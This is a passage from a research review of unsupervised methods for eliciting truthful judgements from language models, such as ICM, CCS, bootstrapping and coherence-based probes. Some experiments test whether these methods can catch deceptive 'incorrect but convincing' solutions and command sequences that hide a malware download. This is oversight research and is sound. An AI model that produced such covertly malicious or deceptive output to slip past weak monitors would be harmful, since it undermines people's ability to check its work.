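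The ordinary search had to fit all the examples into one prompt, which was impractical because each could be thousands of tokens long. The researchers replaced the prompt with fine-tuning. They had the base model label every pair, and then they split the pairs into several groups. For each group, they fine-tuned a model on all the other groups and used it to relabel that group. If two labels contradicted each other, they kept the one with the higher probability and changed the other. This approximates the original score, since the model predicts each label from most of the others instead of all of them.

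Wen and colleagues trained two assistants on 250,000 episodes each, one with the ICM reward model and one with a reward model trained on high-quality human labels. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic used in production, then scored both assistants' replies to prompts from RewardBench, a standard test. The two assistants had equal average scores, but the one trained with ICM scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. They suspect that the human labels were better for mathematics and code, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.

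An average score from another reward model is limited evidence that the two assistants are equally good, especially since the ICM reward model, when tested directly, was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult parts of the test, the model trained on human labels reached 66%, while most of the others scored close to chance. ICM did better where human labels were scarce. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 ICM labels beat 512 human labels by 6%.

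Wen and colleagues made a stronger claim in the June 2025 version of their paper. They used smaller Claude models, and the ICM reward model was more accurate than the human-supervised one (75.0% against 72.2%). The resulting assistant won 60% of direct comparisons. The January 2026 revision replaced this experiment with the one on Claude 4 Sonnet, where the advantage disappeared. So the results don't support a general claim that ICM beats good human labels for training an assistant.

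### Does mutual predictability supply what logic lacks?

Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that CCS often fails to find knowledge because many prominent features satisfy its logical rules. Wen and colleagues reply that ICM addresses this problem by adding mutual predictability, which they consider the most important part of the method. They suggest that mutual predictability enforces subtler forms of consistency than anyone could write down as rules.

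Wen and colleagues' experiments without logical rules partly support this. The search rarely gave every claim the same label on TruthfulQA but almost always did on Alpaca, so the rules were essential there. They conclude that removing the rules often leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged but makes the results less reliable. Shrivastava and colleagues later nearly matched ICM with simpler methods and had trouble reproducing its published results, which casts some doubt on how much mutual predictability contributes.

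Mutual predictability addresses only part of the 2023 criticism. It excludes arbitrary labellings, which would have had zero loss under CCS, but Farquhar and colleagues worried most about features that were not arbitrary. The score rewards any concept that the model can recognise and apply confidently. For example, if a reviewer always approves programs that look tidy, the reviewer's verdicts are easy to predict from one another, perhaps easier than the truth about hidden security flaws.

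The wording of the claims helps determine which concept that is. A commenter on Wen and colleagues' forum post who was replicating the work attributed much of its success to logical consistency and to "semantic anchors" in the prompts, such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness". In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the 2025 paper, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs human input, such as a description of the task.

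That description isn't enough in the poem task from the first section. The prompt did not instruct Llama 70B to prefer poems that mention the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method cannot elicit a concept unless it is "salient" to the base model.

It is less clear which part of ICM caused this failure. The sun labelling breaks no rules, and given enough examples of it, a model should easily predict the remaining labels, so it might score very high. But the search starts with a few random labels and then adds labels the model rates as likely, so it may never get near that solution. Comparing the sun labelling's score with that of the labels ICM chose would settle this. If the sun labelling scored higher, the order of the search would have decided the outcome, and a more thorough search could produce a different answer.

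### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions, where people dispute whether a correct label even exists. It tested four base models on samples from two collections of moral judgements. On Norm Bank, which contains everyday claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Chat versions of the models were less accurate, with or without examples. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels did about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, and sometimes better.

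Results on the second collection, ETHICS, varied with the type of judgement. The smaller Llama model's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak result to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The model may instead have had a less definite concept of what the utilitarian labels meant, but we can't tell which explanation is right without a separate measure of salience.

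They interpret the results as evidence that base models already have considerable ability in moral reasoning. A more cautious reading is that the models can reproduce widely shared moral opinions. Norm Bank records what its participants thought, and its creators released it explicitly as a description, not as a standard of right and wrong. High accuracy on it shows that ICM can recover a coherent human viewpoint without labels. That is a success for someone who wants to know what people generally think about quitting without notice, but anyone who wants answers that don't depend on popular opinion faces the problem that Farquhar and colleagues warned about.

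Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduced social bias. They used 8,094 statements that a particular group of people has, or should have, a particular human right, and counted how often each method failed to affirm them. The average error rate was 12.0% for the base models, 9.9% for the chat models and 4.1% for ICM. But if "True" is the expected answer to every statement, as this way of counting suggests, a method that labelled everything "True" would make no errors. Mutual predictability favours uniform labels, so some of the improvement may come from that tendency rather than from better judgements about human rights. Adding an equal number of statements that deny those rights would help distinguish the two explanations.

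## Why do coherent labels often turn out to be correct?

ICM's labels came close to golden labels on several benchmarks, although neither its logical rules nor its mutual predictability score refers to truth. To find out which parts of the method matter, Shrivastava and colleagues tried much simpler techniques on the same four datasets with the same Llama base models. None of these techniques directly maximises mutual predictability.

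### Simple substitutes for ICM

One substitute puts a few examples in the prompt, labels half of them "True" and half "False" at random, and has the model label a new claim. The random labels contain no information about the right answers, but the examples still show the kind of claim to label and the words to answer with. This makes the task more salient in the labelling sense.

Another substitute has the model label claims without seeing any examples, then enforces consistency by resolving contradictions in favour of the model's most confident answer. If a mathematics problem has several proposed solutions, the method labels the one the model rates highest "True", along with any others that reach the same number, and labels the rest "False".

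In bootstrapping, the model labels one batch of claims without examples, and its labels then serve as examples for the next batch. In the main version, the researchers put eight such labels in each prompt, collected the model's new predictions, and used 128 of these in the prompts for the test questions.

The results differed between datasets. The consistency column is for fine-tuning on labels that the model produced without examples and the researchers then made consistent.

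| Dataset | Random labels in the prompt | Enforced consistency | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Within 1 point of golden labels, with a single example | Almost matches golden labels | Little left to gain |
| GSM8K | About 61%, against 68% for golden labels | Almost matches golden labels | Helps after at least two rounds |
| TruthfulQA | About 13 points better than no examples | Falls short of golden labels | Closer to golden labels with each round |
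| Author gender | Worse than no examples | – | Matches golden labels after one round |

Random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many golden examples. Bootstrapping with consistency enforced after each round closed 83–100% of it. Fine-tuning the models with this combination closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on golden labels.

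On Alpaca, a single random label did almost as well as golden examples, so correct labels in the prompt hardly mattered. ICM's success there is therefore weak evidence that coherence identifies correct labels. GSM8K is a better test, because random labels gained only about 10 of the 17 points that golden examples gained. The remaining 7 points depended on the labels being right, and bootstrapping recovered some of them.

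Shrivastava and colleagues suspected that ICM labels easy claims first, and they also tested whether this helps. They kept only the 64 most confident "True" and 64 most confident "False" predictions from each batch of 512. This improved first-round results on TruthfulQA, but after more rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

These results don't rule out a role for mutual predictability. In bootstrapping, the model chooses each new label based on earlier ones, which often makes the labels easier to predict from one another. The comparison with ICM's published scores may also favour the substitutes, because the prompts in the ICM code ended with a stray space. Llama models are more likely to follow such a space with a number than with a word. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt had no examples and more when it had random ones, so ICM might also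 do better without it.

### Larger training sets

The match with golden labels disappeared when the researchers used more data. Wen and colleagues trained on about 2,000 examples, but GSM8K and Alpaca offer more than ten times as many. With about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on golden labels gained roughly 10 points. The substitutes gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some fell to about 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

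The collapse occurred when the model kept generating new labels during training. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented it. But combining enforced consistency with labels from random examples or bootstrapping still gave no improvement over the small training sets. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale.

Unsupervised labels are competitive only in the small experiments. One proposed explanation is that a large set of golden labels teaches the model something new, while a small set mostly brings out abilities it already has. A model's own labels can specify the task, but they can't easily supply knowledge the model lacks. Matching golden labels on 2,000 examples is therefore a less demanding test than it first appears.

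### Attempts to reproduce ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran the official ICM code on two of the datasets. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that these were the settings they had used. Other researchers reported similar problems.

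Stopping the search at 75% would have given a good result, but someone without correct labels can't tell when accuracy peaks. The researchers therefore considered it unfair to report the peak as ICM's performance.

The fall in accuracy has two possible explanations, which accuracy alone can't distinguish. If ICM's score kept rising while accuracy fell, the wrong labels were more coherent, and a better search would make the problem worse. If the score fell too, the search failed to find a good solution.

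Such checks are difficult because they require a lot of computation. ICM runs the model once for every claim already labelled to evaluate a single change, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of claims. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four high-end processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

### How the TruthfulQA rule reveals answers

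The TruthfulQA rule comes from the golden labels, so London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg must all get the same label as answers to the question about Europe's biggest city without a national government.

Shrivastava and colleagues point out that ICM could reach the correct labels even if the model recognised none of the answers as wrong. The four statements contradict one another, so a prompt that labels them all "True" is odd, and those labels may be harder for the model to predict than four "False" labels. The correct labels would then score higher on mutual predictability, without the model needing any knowledge of European cities.

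A rule that didn't use golden labels could still require that at most one of the four cities is the biggest. That would allow five labellings, one with every answer false and four with a single true answer. The rule in the experiments allows only two. The GSM8K rule doesn't use golden labels, because it depends only on whether two solutions reach the same number.

The researchers applied the same rule to their own consistency methods to keep the comparison fair, so those TruthfulQA scores may also be too high. Random labels and ordinary bootstrapping also improved accuracy on TruthfulQA without using the rule, so the leak can't explain all of the gains.

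### Coherence as a short description

Qiu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why coherent answers might be correct. They treat a set of answers as coherent if a model can describe the whole set briefly. Their measure is the sequential score from the previous section, in which the model predicts each answer from only the earlier ones. The coherence of a set of answers π is

χ(π) = Σₙ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

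where aₙ is the answer to question n. This sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the complete set. In information theory, recording an outcome with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, so −χ(π) is the length of the set's description. If a model has no idea about 100 yes/no answers, recording them takes 100 bits. If it gives each one a probability of 0.9 in light of the earlier ones, they take about 15 bits.

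The paper's example uses two questions about sauces. The model gives a probability of 0.3 that a person uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It divides the other 0.7 equally among four combinations, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, so each gets 0.175. Mayonnaise is not the most likely answer to either question. Mustard on burgers, for example, has a total probability of 0.35. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, because it takes 1.74 bits to describe, compared with 2.51 for each of the others. Maximising coherence can therefore produce answers that differ from the model's best guess on individual questions.

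Description length helps with learning because few sets of answers have short descriptions. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer 100 yes/no questions, at most 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, can have a description of 15 bits or less. If one of these agrees with many answers already known to be correct, the agreement is unlikely to be luck. Statisticians use the same reasoning when they penalise complicated explanations of data, a practice called regularisation.

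### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Qiu and colleagues concerns a learner that has some correct labels. It receives N of them, for questions drawn at random, and chooses the set of answers that maximises accuracy on those labels minus a penalty for description length. The penalty uses a prior P, which gives a probability to every possible set of answers. Then for any distribution Q over sets of answers, with probability 1 − δ, the learner's accuracy is at least

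E_Q[accuracy] − √(2·log₂(1/δ)/N) − c·[H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)]

Here E_Q[accuracy] is the average accuracy of sets drawn from Q, and c is a positive factor that shrinks as N grows. H(Q) measures how spread out Q is, and KL(Q‖P) measures how poorly P approximates Q. (The theorem as printed has the opposite sign on H(Q), but an identity in its proof gives the sign used here. The conclusion about the prior is the same either way.)

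Only the KL term depends on the choice of prior, so if Q is the distribution that the correct answers come from, the guarantee is strongest for the prior closest to Q. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best available prior because it has learned from the largest and most representative sample.

That last step is an argument about language models, not part of the proof. A base model approximates the distribution of text that people write, which includes misconceptions, fiction and outdated science. It approximates the distribution of correct answers well only on subjects where people mostly write what is true.

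The theorem also assumes that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the average description length of the sets drawn from Q. If that average is 200 bits, the square-root term alone makes the guarantee worthless unless N is well above 400. More importantly, ICM has no correct labels for its task, so N = 0 and the theorem doesn't guarantee anything.

Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence under a pretrained model has much the same effect as fitting correct labels, because the model has already learned from many true statements. They give a heuristic argument but say they haven't proved it.

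In their abstract, Qiu and colleagues call coherence optimisation the optimal method of its kind and describe debate, bootstrapping and ICM as special cases of it. They qualify both claims in the current text. "Optimal" means that a pretrained prior maximises a lower bound on accuracy in the worst case, and another method could still do better on typical problems. They have not compared coherence with other forms of regularisation with equal compute, and they call this comparison the most important next step.

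Of debate, bootstrapping and ICM, only debate fits the theory exactly. Two copies of a model argue for and against a claim, and each repeatedly revises its argument in response to the other. This is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard technique that redraws one part of a solution at a time while holding the rest fixed. Bootstrapping approximates the same process, but the approximation gets worse as the sampling concentrates on the most coherent answers. ICM is closely related but doesn't fit exactly, because mutual predictability also uses later labels.

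### Preliminary experiments

Qiu and colleagues tested parts of the theory on a small scale. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and others meant to be "incorrect but convincing". A very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it rated each solution individually. But honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than deceptive ones did, so they scored higher on a measure of mutual predictability.

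The measure worked even though the judge was far too weak to follow the mathematics, but it is only one part of coherence. The coherence of a set of solutions equals their individual log-probabilities plus the gain from seeing them together. In this experiment, the individual log-probabilities were higher for deceptive solutions, while the gain was higher for honest ones. Maximising coherence means maximising the sum of the two, so it could favour either kind of solution.

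In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered 100 school mathematics problems and then revised its answers over 40 rounds of Gibbs sampling. In the best configuration, average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, and that round came about halfway through. Some of that difference is luck, since picking the best of 40 rounds favours chance high scores, but Qiu and colleagues also describe a risk of optimising coherence too far. One remedy they suggest is stopping early, which requires some way to measure accuracy. The failed Alpaca replication had the same problem.

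### Agreement between rewordings

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, prove a firmer guarantee for a different kind of coherence. They call a model coherent if it gives the same output for inputs that mean the same thing, such as a question and its paraphrase. To improve a base model π₀, they replace it with π̂, the coherent model closest to it. If the ideal model π* is itself coherent, then

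D(π*, π̂) ≤ D(π*, π₀) − D(π̂, π₀)

where D is an average distance between the models' outputs, such as squared distance. The new model is therefore at least as close to the ideal as the old one, and the further the correction moved the model, the larger the guaranteed improvement. The proof is a generalisation of Pythagoras's theorem and needs no labels.

Suppose a base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 on one wording of a question and 0.3 on another, and both wordings are equally common. The closest coherent model, measured by squared distance, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 on both.

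| Right answer | Average squared error before | Average squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| No | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The error falls by 0.09 whichever answer is right, so the guarantee holds but can't help us decide between "Yes" and "No". If the right answer is "No", the base model leaned the right way on one of the two wordings, but the improved model leans the wrong way on both. Accuracy can fall like this because the guarantee is only that the distance shrinks.

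Mohri and colleagues also cover ideal models that are slightly incoherent. For squared distance, their result still guarantees an improvement if the correction moves the base model more than four times as far as the ideal model is from the nearest coherent one. For the usual logarithmic measure, the guarantee needs an extra condition that keeps probabilities away from zero.

This definition of coherence is much narrower than that of Qiu and colleagues. It connects different wordings of one question, but it doesn't connect the answer about cats to the answer about the Sun. Its guarantee is also weaker, because averaging over wordings removes only the errors that vary with wording. If the model gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, its answers are already coherent and the correction doesn't change them.

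### When the model's prior favours a false answer

Both theories start from what the model already believes and make it more regular. For description length, an example with three questions shows when this leads to the truth: "Does the Sun orbit the Earth?", "Is the Earth motionless?" and "Are the heavens unchanging?" Aristotle would have answered "Yes" to all three, but the correct answers are all "No". Suppose a model expects a 60% chance that the answers come from a follower of Aristotle and a 40% chance that they come from a modern astronomer, and expects either to give their usual answer 95% of the time.

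| Set of answers | Probability | Description length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's on all three | 0.514 | 0.96 |
| Correct on all three | 0.343 | 1.54 |
| One particular answer correct, the other two Aristotle's | 0.028 | 5.16 |
| Two particular answers correct, the third Aristotle's | 0.019 | 5.68 |

The mixed sets score much lower on coherence, but Aristotle's answers score higher than the correct ones. Adding more questions of the same kind would make most mixed sets even less likely, but Aristotle's answers would keep their lead of about 0.6 bits, which comes entirely from the 60–40 split that the model started with. If we reversed the split, the correct set would be the most coherent.

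Qiu and colleagues address the objection that their method might find a "coherent-but-false" set of answers, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that pretraining makes most such sets unlikely because such sets contradict the facts in the training text. Their argument requires the true set of answers to have a shorter description than the average set drawn from the model's prior, but it doesn't require the model to favour the truth on every question.

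The example meets this condition, since the correct answers have a description length of 1.54 bits and sets drawn from this prior average 1.79 bits, yet the most coherent set is still false. Without labels, the true set has to be shorter than every rival, not just shorter than average, which is the salience prior again with salience measured in bits.

The condition probably holds for most questions about cats and arithmetic, where the training text is largely correct. But for the program that no reviewer can check, the shortest description may well be a simple rule such as "tidy code is safe".

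Qiu and colleagues also report a case where coherence favoured a feature unrelated to truth. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, and ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They acknowledge choosing the set-up where this effect was clearest, and they measured style, not correctness. Still, the style that spread suited only four of the 16 questions.

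## Do salient features still win on more realistic data, and do the proposed repairs work?

The 2023 experiments used features that real datasets rarely contain, such as a random word at the end of every film review. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested unsupervised methods against more natural features that already cause problems in language models, including agreement with an authority, political leaning and toxicity. They also tried several ways to fix the failures they found.

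### What the study tested

Each method could use a base model, hard questions without labels, and much easier questions with labels. Most tests used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and some used the 70-billion-parameter version.

The prompting methods gave the model a claim and compared the probabilities of two possible next words, such as "True" and "False". The prompt contained either no examples, examples with random labels, or examples that the model had labelled through bootstrapping. The probes included CCS, PCA, an untrained random probe and an easy-to-hard probe. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on easy examples with reliable labels, in this case statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would also work on hard ones. One prompting method and one probe used golden labels and served as ceilings.

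They used bootstrapping instead of ICM, because Shrivastava and colleagues had found that it produces similarly accurate labels with much less compute. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about ICM. Still, ICM's logical rules would probably not have helped much, because someone can always side with a professor without breaking them.

The set-up slightly favoured the probes because the researchers made two choices that require labels. They read the activations at the layer where CCS did best on ordinary mathematics problems, and they used ground-truth labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true".

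### A professor, punctuation and tense

Each problem from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, came with one correct and one incorrect solution. The methods had to judge whether the first was "more correct" than the second. The researchers added an extra feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

| Added feature | What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a professor | The prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as the chosen solution | A fall of more than 10 points for most methods |
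| Punctuation | The chosen solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points of the original for most methods |
| Tense | The chosen solution was in the past or future tense | Within 2 points of the original for most methods |

The professor differs from the other two features because a professor's answer is normally good evidence, and a reader who couldn't do the sum would be sensible to accept it. In this dataset the professor is right only half the time, but a model can't infer that from a single problem. So some of the fall in accuracy, at least for prompting without examples, may be a reasonable response to misleading evidence. It is still a failure if the aim is to find out what the model can work out for itself.

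The results for punctuation and tense are mildly encouraging. Both features sort the problems as consistently as correctness does, yet they barely affected most methods. On school mathematics, correctness is evidently more salient than some other features.

### Political leaning and toxicity

Two further tests used features already in the data. LIAR is a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. Every method's predictions matched political leaning better than factual correctness when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing. Almost all still did when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. The only exceptions were ensembles of PCA components, which combine many directions.

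The answers may match political leaning because the model represents only weakly which claims are correct, so a competing feature doesn't have to be very strong to determine the answers. This is more likely than missing knowledge alone, which would produce answers unrelated to either label. Missing knowledge may still contribute, since checking a politician's claim about a budget often takes a specific figure that an 8-billion-parameter model may not have.

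In Civil Comments, a dataset of readers' comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. The answers from every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. This is less damaging than the result on LIAR, since a sexually explicit comment may well be toxic too.

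From these results, Canavan and colleagues hypothesise that political leaning is more salient than factual correctness, that toxicity is more salient than sexual explicitness, and that the methods label examples mainly by the most salient feature. The same results are their only evidence for which features are more salient, since nobody measured beforehand how prominent each one was.

The paired prompts help a little with this circularity. Two different questions about the same statements produced the same kind of answer, so the outcome depended more on the statements and the model than on the question. It also helps that probes, which read activations, and prompting methods, which don't, usually failed in the same direction. A proper test would rank the features on one set of statements, perhaps by how much of the variation among the pair differences each explains, and predict which of them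 CCS finds on another set.

### Unbalanced data and questions without an answer

If every claim in the training set has the same label, subtracting the average activations should remove truth too. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected, but as well as usual or better when all of them were incorrect. The methods may still work on incorrect solutions because subtracting an average leaves some of them standing out as more clearly wrong than others. But the same should apply to correct solutions, so this doesn't explain the asymmetry.

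A test with computer commands more closely resembles the program that nobody can check. Each example was a sequence of ten commands, written mostly by GPT-4o mini. Some sequences were honest work on an assigned task, and others used the task as cover for downloading and running a dummy malware file. Almost all sequences would be safe in real use, so the researchers tried training sets that were 50%, 99% and 100% safe.

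The methods were scored by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, no method that used the training set got above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which learned only from comparisons of numbers, reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one.

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that performance was already low with a balanced training set, and they blame competing features such as answer length. The data also contains a shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a method could beat guessing by recognising that model's style, without judging safety.

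The last dataset mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as views on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give every opinion a middling score. The researchers measured this as the share of the total variance in scores that came from within the mathematics problems. This share is 100% if every opinion gets the average mathematics score, and 50% if the two kinds of question have the same spread of scores.

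Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics questions. If the mathematics and opinion questions have the same average score, 60% means that the opinion scores spread about 82% as widely as the mathematics scores. Some methods had simply learned to tell mathematics from politics, which the researchers acknowledge is an artificially easy distinction.

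Bootstrapping's failure was more interesting because it settled on a political viewpoint that the prompt didn't mention, labelling all the politically liberal answers correct. When some CCS probes followed an anti-capitalist character in 2023, by contrast, the prompt had explained her views. The political questions have no right answer, though, so bootstrapping didn't choose a viewpoint over the truth.

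### Normalising within clusters

Researchers have proposed several repairs, and each depends on its own assumption about how truth differs from competing features. No published work seems to have tested any of them on a model released in 2026 or proposed a newer repair since the February study, although a recent preprint would be easy to miss.

Laurito and colleagues try to remove the competing feature before training the probe. Their method, Cluster-Norm, averages the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair and groups pairs whose averages are similar. It then normalises the two halves separately within each group, instead of across the whole dataset.

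The random-word experiment shows why this can work. As before, a is the answer in the text, w is the extra word and s is the review's sentiment, and each is 1 or −1. The misleading feature was a × w, and truth is a × s. If the groups split by the extra word, every text in the "Banana" group has w = 1, so a × w equals a. That value is the same for all the "positive" texts in the group, so subtracting their average removes it. The reviews in the group still differ in sentiment, so a × s remains.

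The same algebra shows how the repair can fail. The review appears in both halves of the pair, so its sentiment can remain in the average. If the groups split by sentiment instead, the repair removes the truth feature.

| The groups split by | Misleading feature, a × w | Truth, a × s |
|---|---|---|
| The extra word | Removed | Kept |
| The review's sentiment | Kept | Removed |
| Both | Removed | Removed |

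Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that Cluster-Norm assumes the pair averages contain no information about the right answer, which they say seems to hold in practice. The method therefore reverses the usual assumption about salience, and works best when the competing feature stands out in the pair averages and the right answer doesn't.

Their main results are for Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last row comes from questions about common misconceptions, with no competing feature added.

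| Test | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random word | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Plain question, no added feature | CCS | 66 | 65 | 81 |

These are large gains against the random word, and Cluster-Norm also helped on five other models. It did not reduce sensitivity to the prompt. A prompt telling the model to take each claim literally and avoid common myths raised CCS accuracy from 66% to 73% with the usual normalisation and from 65% to 74% with Cluster-Norm. The researchers expected Cluster-Norm to make no difference here, because the prompt adds no distracting feature to remove.

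The same experiments suggest that the problem may be smaller than the 2023 results implied. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion, although accuracy still dropped to near chance. On other models, probes followed her opinion more often, but less often than in the 2023 study. When the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, the 2023 effect didn't replicate on any of three models, and CCS stayed accurate with either normalisation.

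When Canavan and colleagues tried Cluster-Norm on the mathematics problems with the professor, it didn't appreciably improve CCS or PCA. They don't explain why. Possibly it's because the professor gives a different number each time, so there is no repeated word for the groups to form around. The groups would instead have to separate pairs by whether the professor's number matches the first or the second solution, which may be much less visible in a pair's average than "Banana" was.

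### Requiring the same answer to every paraphrase

Truth doesn't depend on wording, so another repair asks for a direction along which paraphrases of a claim get similar scores. A team at EleutherAI and elsewhere began work on this in 2023 and called the method VINC-S. It looks for the direction that maximises a weighted sum of four terms:

- variance, or how widely the texts spread along the direction
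- invariance, or how little paraphrases of the same claim differ
- negative covariance, or how strongly the two halves of a pair move in opposite directions
- supervision, or how far apart labelled true and false examples lie

The best direction has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random start as it does in CCS.

The team tested VINC-S on the models of Mallen and Belrose that make systematic errors when the prompt contains "Bob" but answer truthfully when it contains "Alice". The team trained each probe on easy questions with "Alice" and tested it on hard questions with "Bob". The test is demanding because the probe has to find the right answer where the model's output is wrong. The figures are averages over all layers.

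| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Variance and negative covariance only, close to PCA | 0.611 |
| Supervision only | 0.63 |
| Best settings, which used variance but not negative covariance | 0.648 |

The gains are small, and even 0.648 may be slightly too high, because the team found those settings by comparing many combinations on the same benchmark. They call the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful", though they think paraphrase invariance might have been slightly useful.

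The variance term turned out to be important, although the team had suspected it wasn't useful because there is no principled reason why truth should vary widely. The negative covariance term, which expresses consistency between a claim and its negation, made the results worse when the team averaged over all layers. On this benchmark, searching for a salient direction did more to find truth than searching for a consistent one. This is only suggestive, because both effects were small and the contrast pairs were unlike the text on which the models had been fine-tuned.

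Even a successful version would remove only the competing features that change with wording. It could help if questions beginning with "What" and "Why" formed a misleading pattern, since rephrasing can usually change the opening word. It wouldn't help with LIAR, because a left-wing statement stays left-wing when reworded, and the professor's answer is the same number however the prompt introduces it.

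### Adding labelled easy examples

Someone who can't label the hard questions can often label easy ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones, which were the comparisons of numbers. They hoped the CCS loss would find concepts present in the hard data and the easy labels would exclude the wrong ones.

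This combination followed political leaning on LIAR like the other probes, and it also failed to separate sexual explicitness from toxicity. A small example shows how a probe can pass the easy test and still fail the hard one. Suppose its score for a claim is

score = t + 3l

where t is 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and l is 1 for a left-wing claim, −1 for a right-wing claim and 0 for a claim about numbers. On the easy examples l is always 0, so the score equals t and every answer is right. On political statements, 3l outweighs t every time, so the probe sorts them by leaning. The supervised loss never penalises the political part because it never sees a political statement. The CCS loss can even reward it, since a larger score makes for more confident answers.

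Easy labels can therefore exclude only the features that give wrong answers on the easy examples. For LIAR, obviously true and obviously false political statements would be better examples than comparisons of numbers, as long as both kinds came from each side of politics. The researchers tried adding more labelled datasets, but these also contained simple statements that had little to do with the task. In preliminary tests on mathematics with the extra features, the easy-to-hard probe performed about the same when these datasets were added.

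On the commands dataset, such labels sometimes carry over surprisingly far. The easy-to-hard probe scored 0.87 on the larger model, which is hard to explain unless the model uses some of the same directions for true sums and for correct verdicts on computer commands. The much weaker result on the smaller model suggests that this transfer depends on the model, which fits the earlier finding that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models.

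### Combining many probes

Even if truth isn't the most prominent feature, it might be among the first hundred. Canavan and colleagues added up the scores from 128 or 256 directions, using either random probes or the top principal components, and tried two ways of weighting them.

Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time, with a weight of 1 if a probe agrees with the current ensemble on more than half the examples and −1 if it doesn't. The negative weight flips probes that point the wrong way, so they don't cancel out the others. But this only helps if truth is the main thing the probes have in common. If most of them partly detect the professor's choice, the ensemble will detect that instead.

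The alternative weights each probe by its AUROC on the number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. But in an ensemble of 128, a single probe that good would have only 30% of the total weight if the other 127 were at chance.

The study's one clear success came from the ensembles of principal components, the only methods that did not mainly follow political leaning when the prompt asked for factual correctness. They did not repeat this success on Civil Comments, and no ensemble was reliable across all the tests. Without labels, a user could not tell whether an ensemble would work on their dataset.

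The researchers also rescaled the probes to have the same spread of scores on the training set, so that the highest-variance directions wouldn't dominate the ensemble. This made performance worse on the mathematics problems with the professor. Presumably the prominent directions carried more information about correctness than the obscure ones did, even with a strong competing feature present. Salience can be a useful guide to truth on average but still be unreliable for choosing the single best direction.

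### Making the task more salient by further training

The repairs described so far do not change the model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) examines whether further training can make the desired task more salient to the model. The paper trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising a model more capable than they are. It measures success as the share of the accuracy gap that the strong model recovers, where the gap is between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels.

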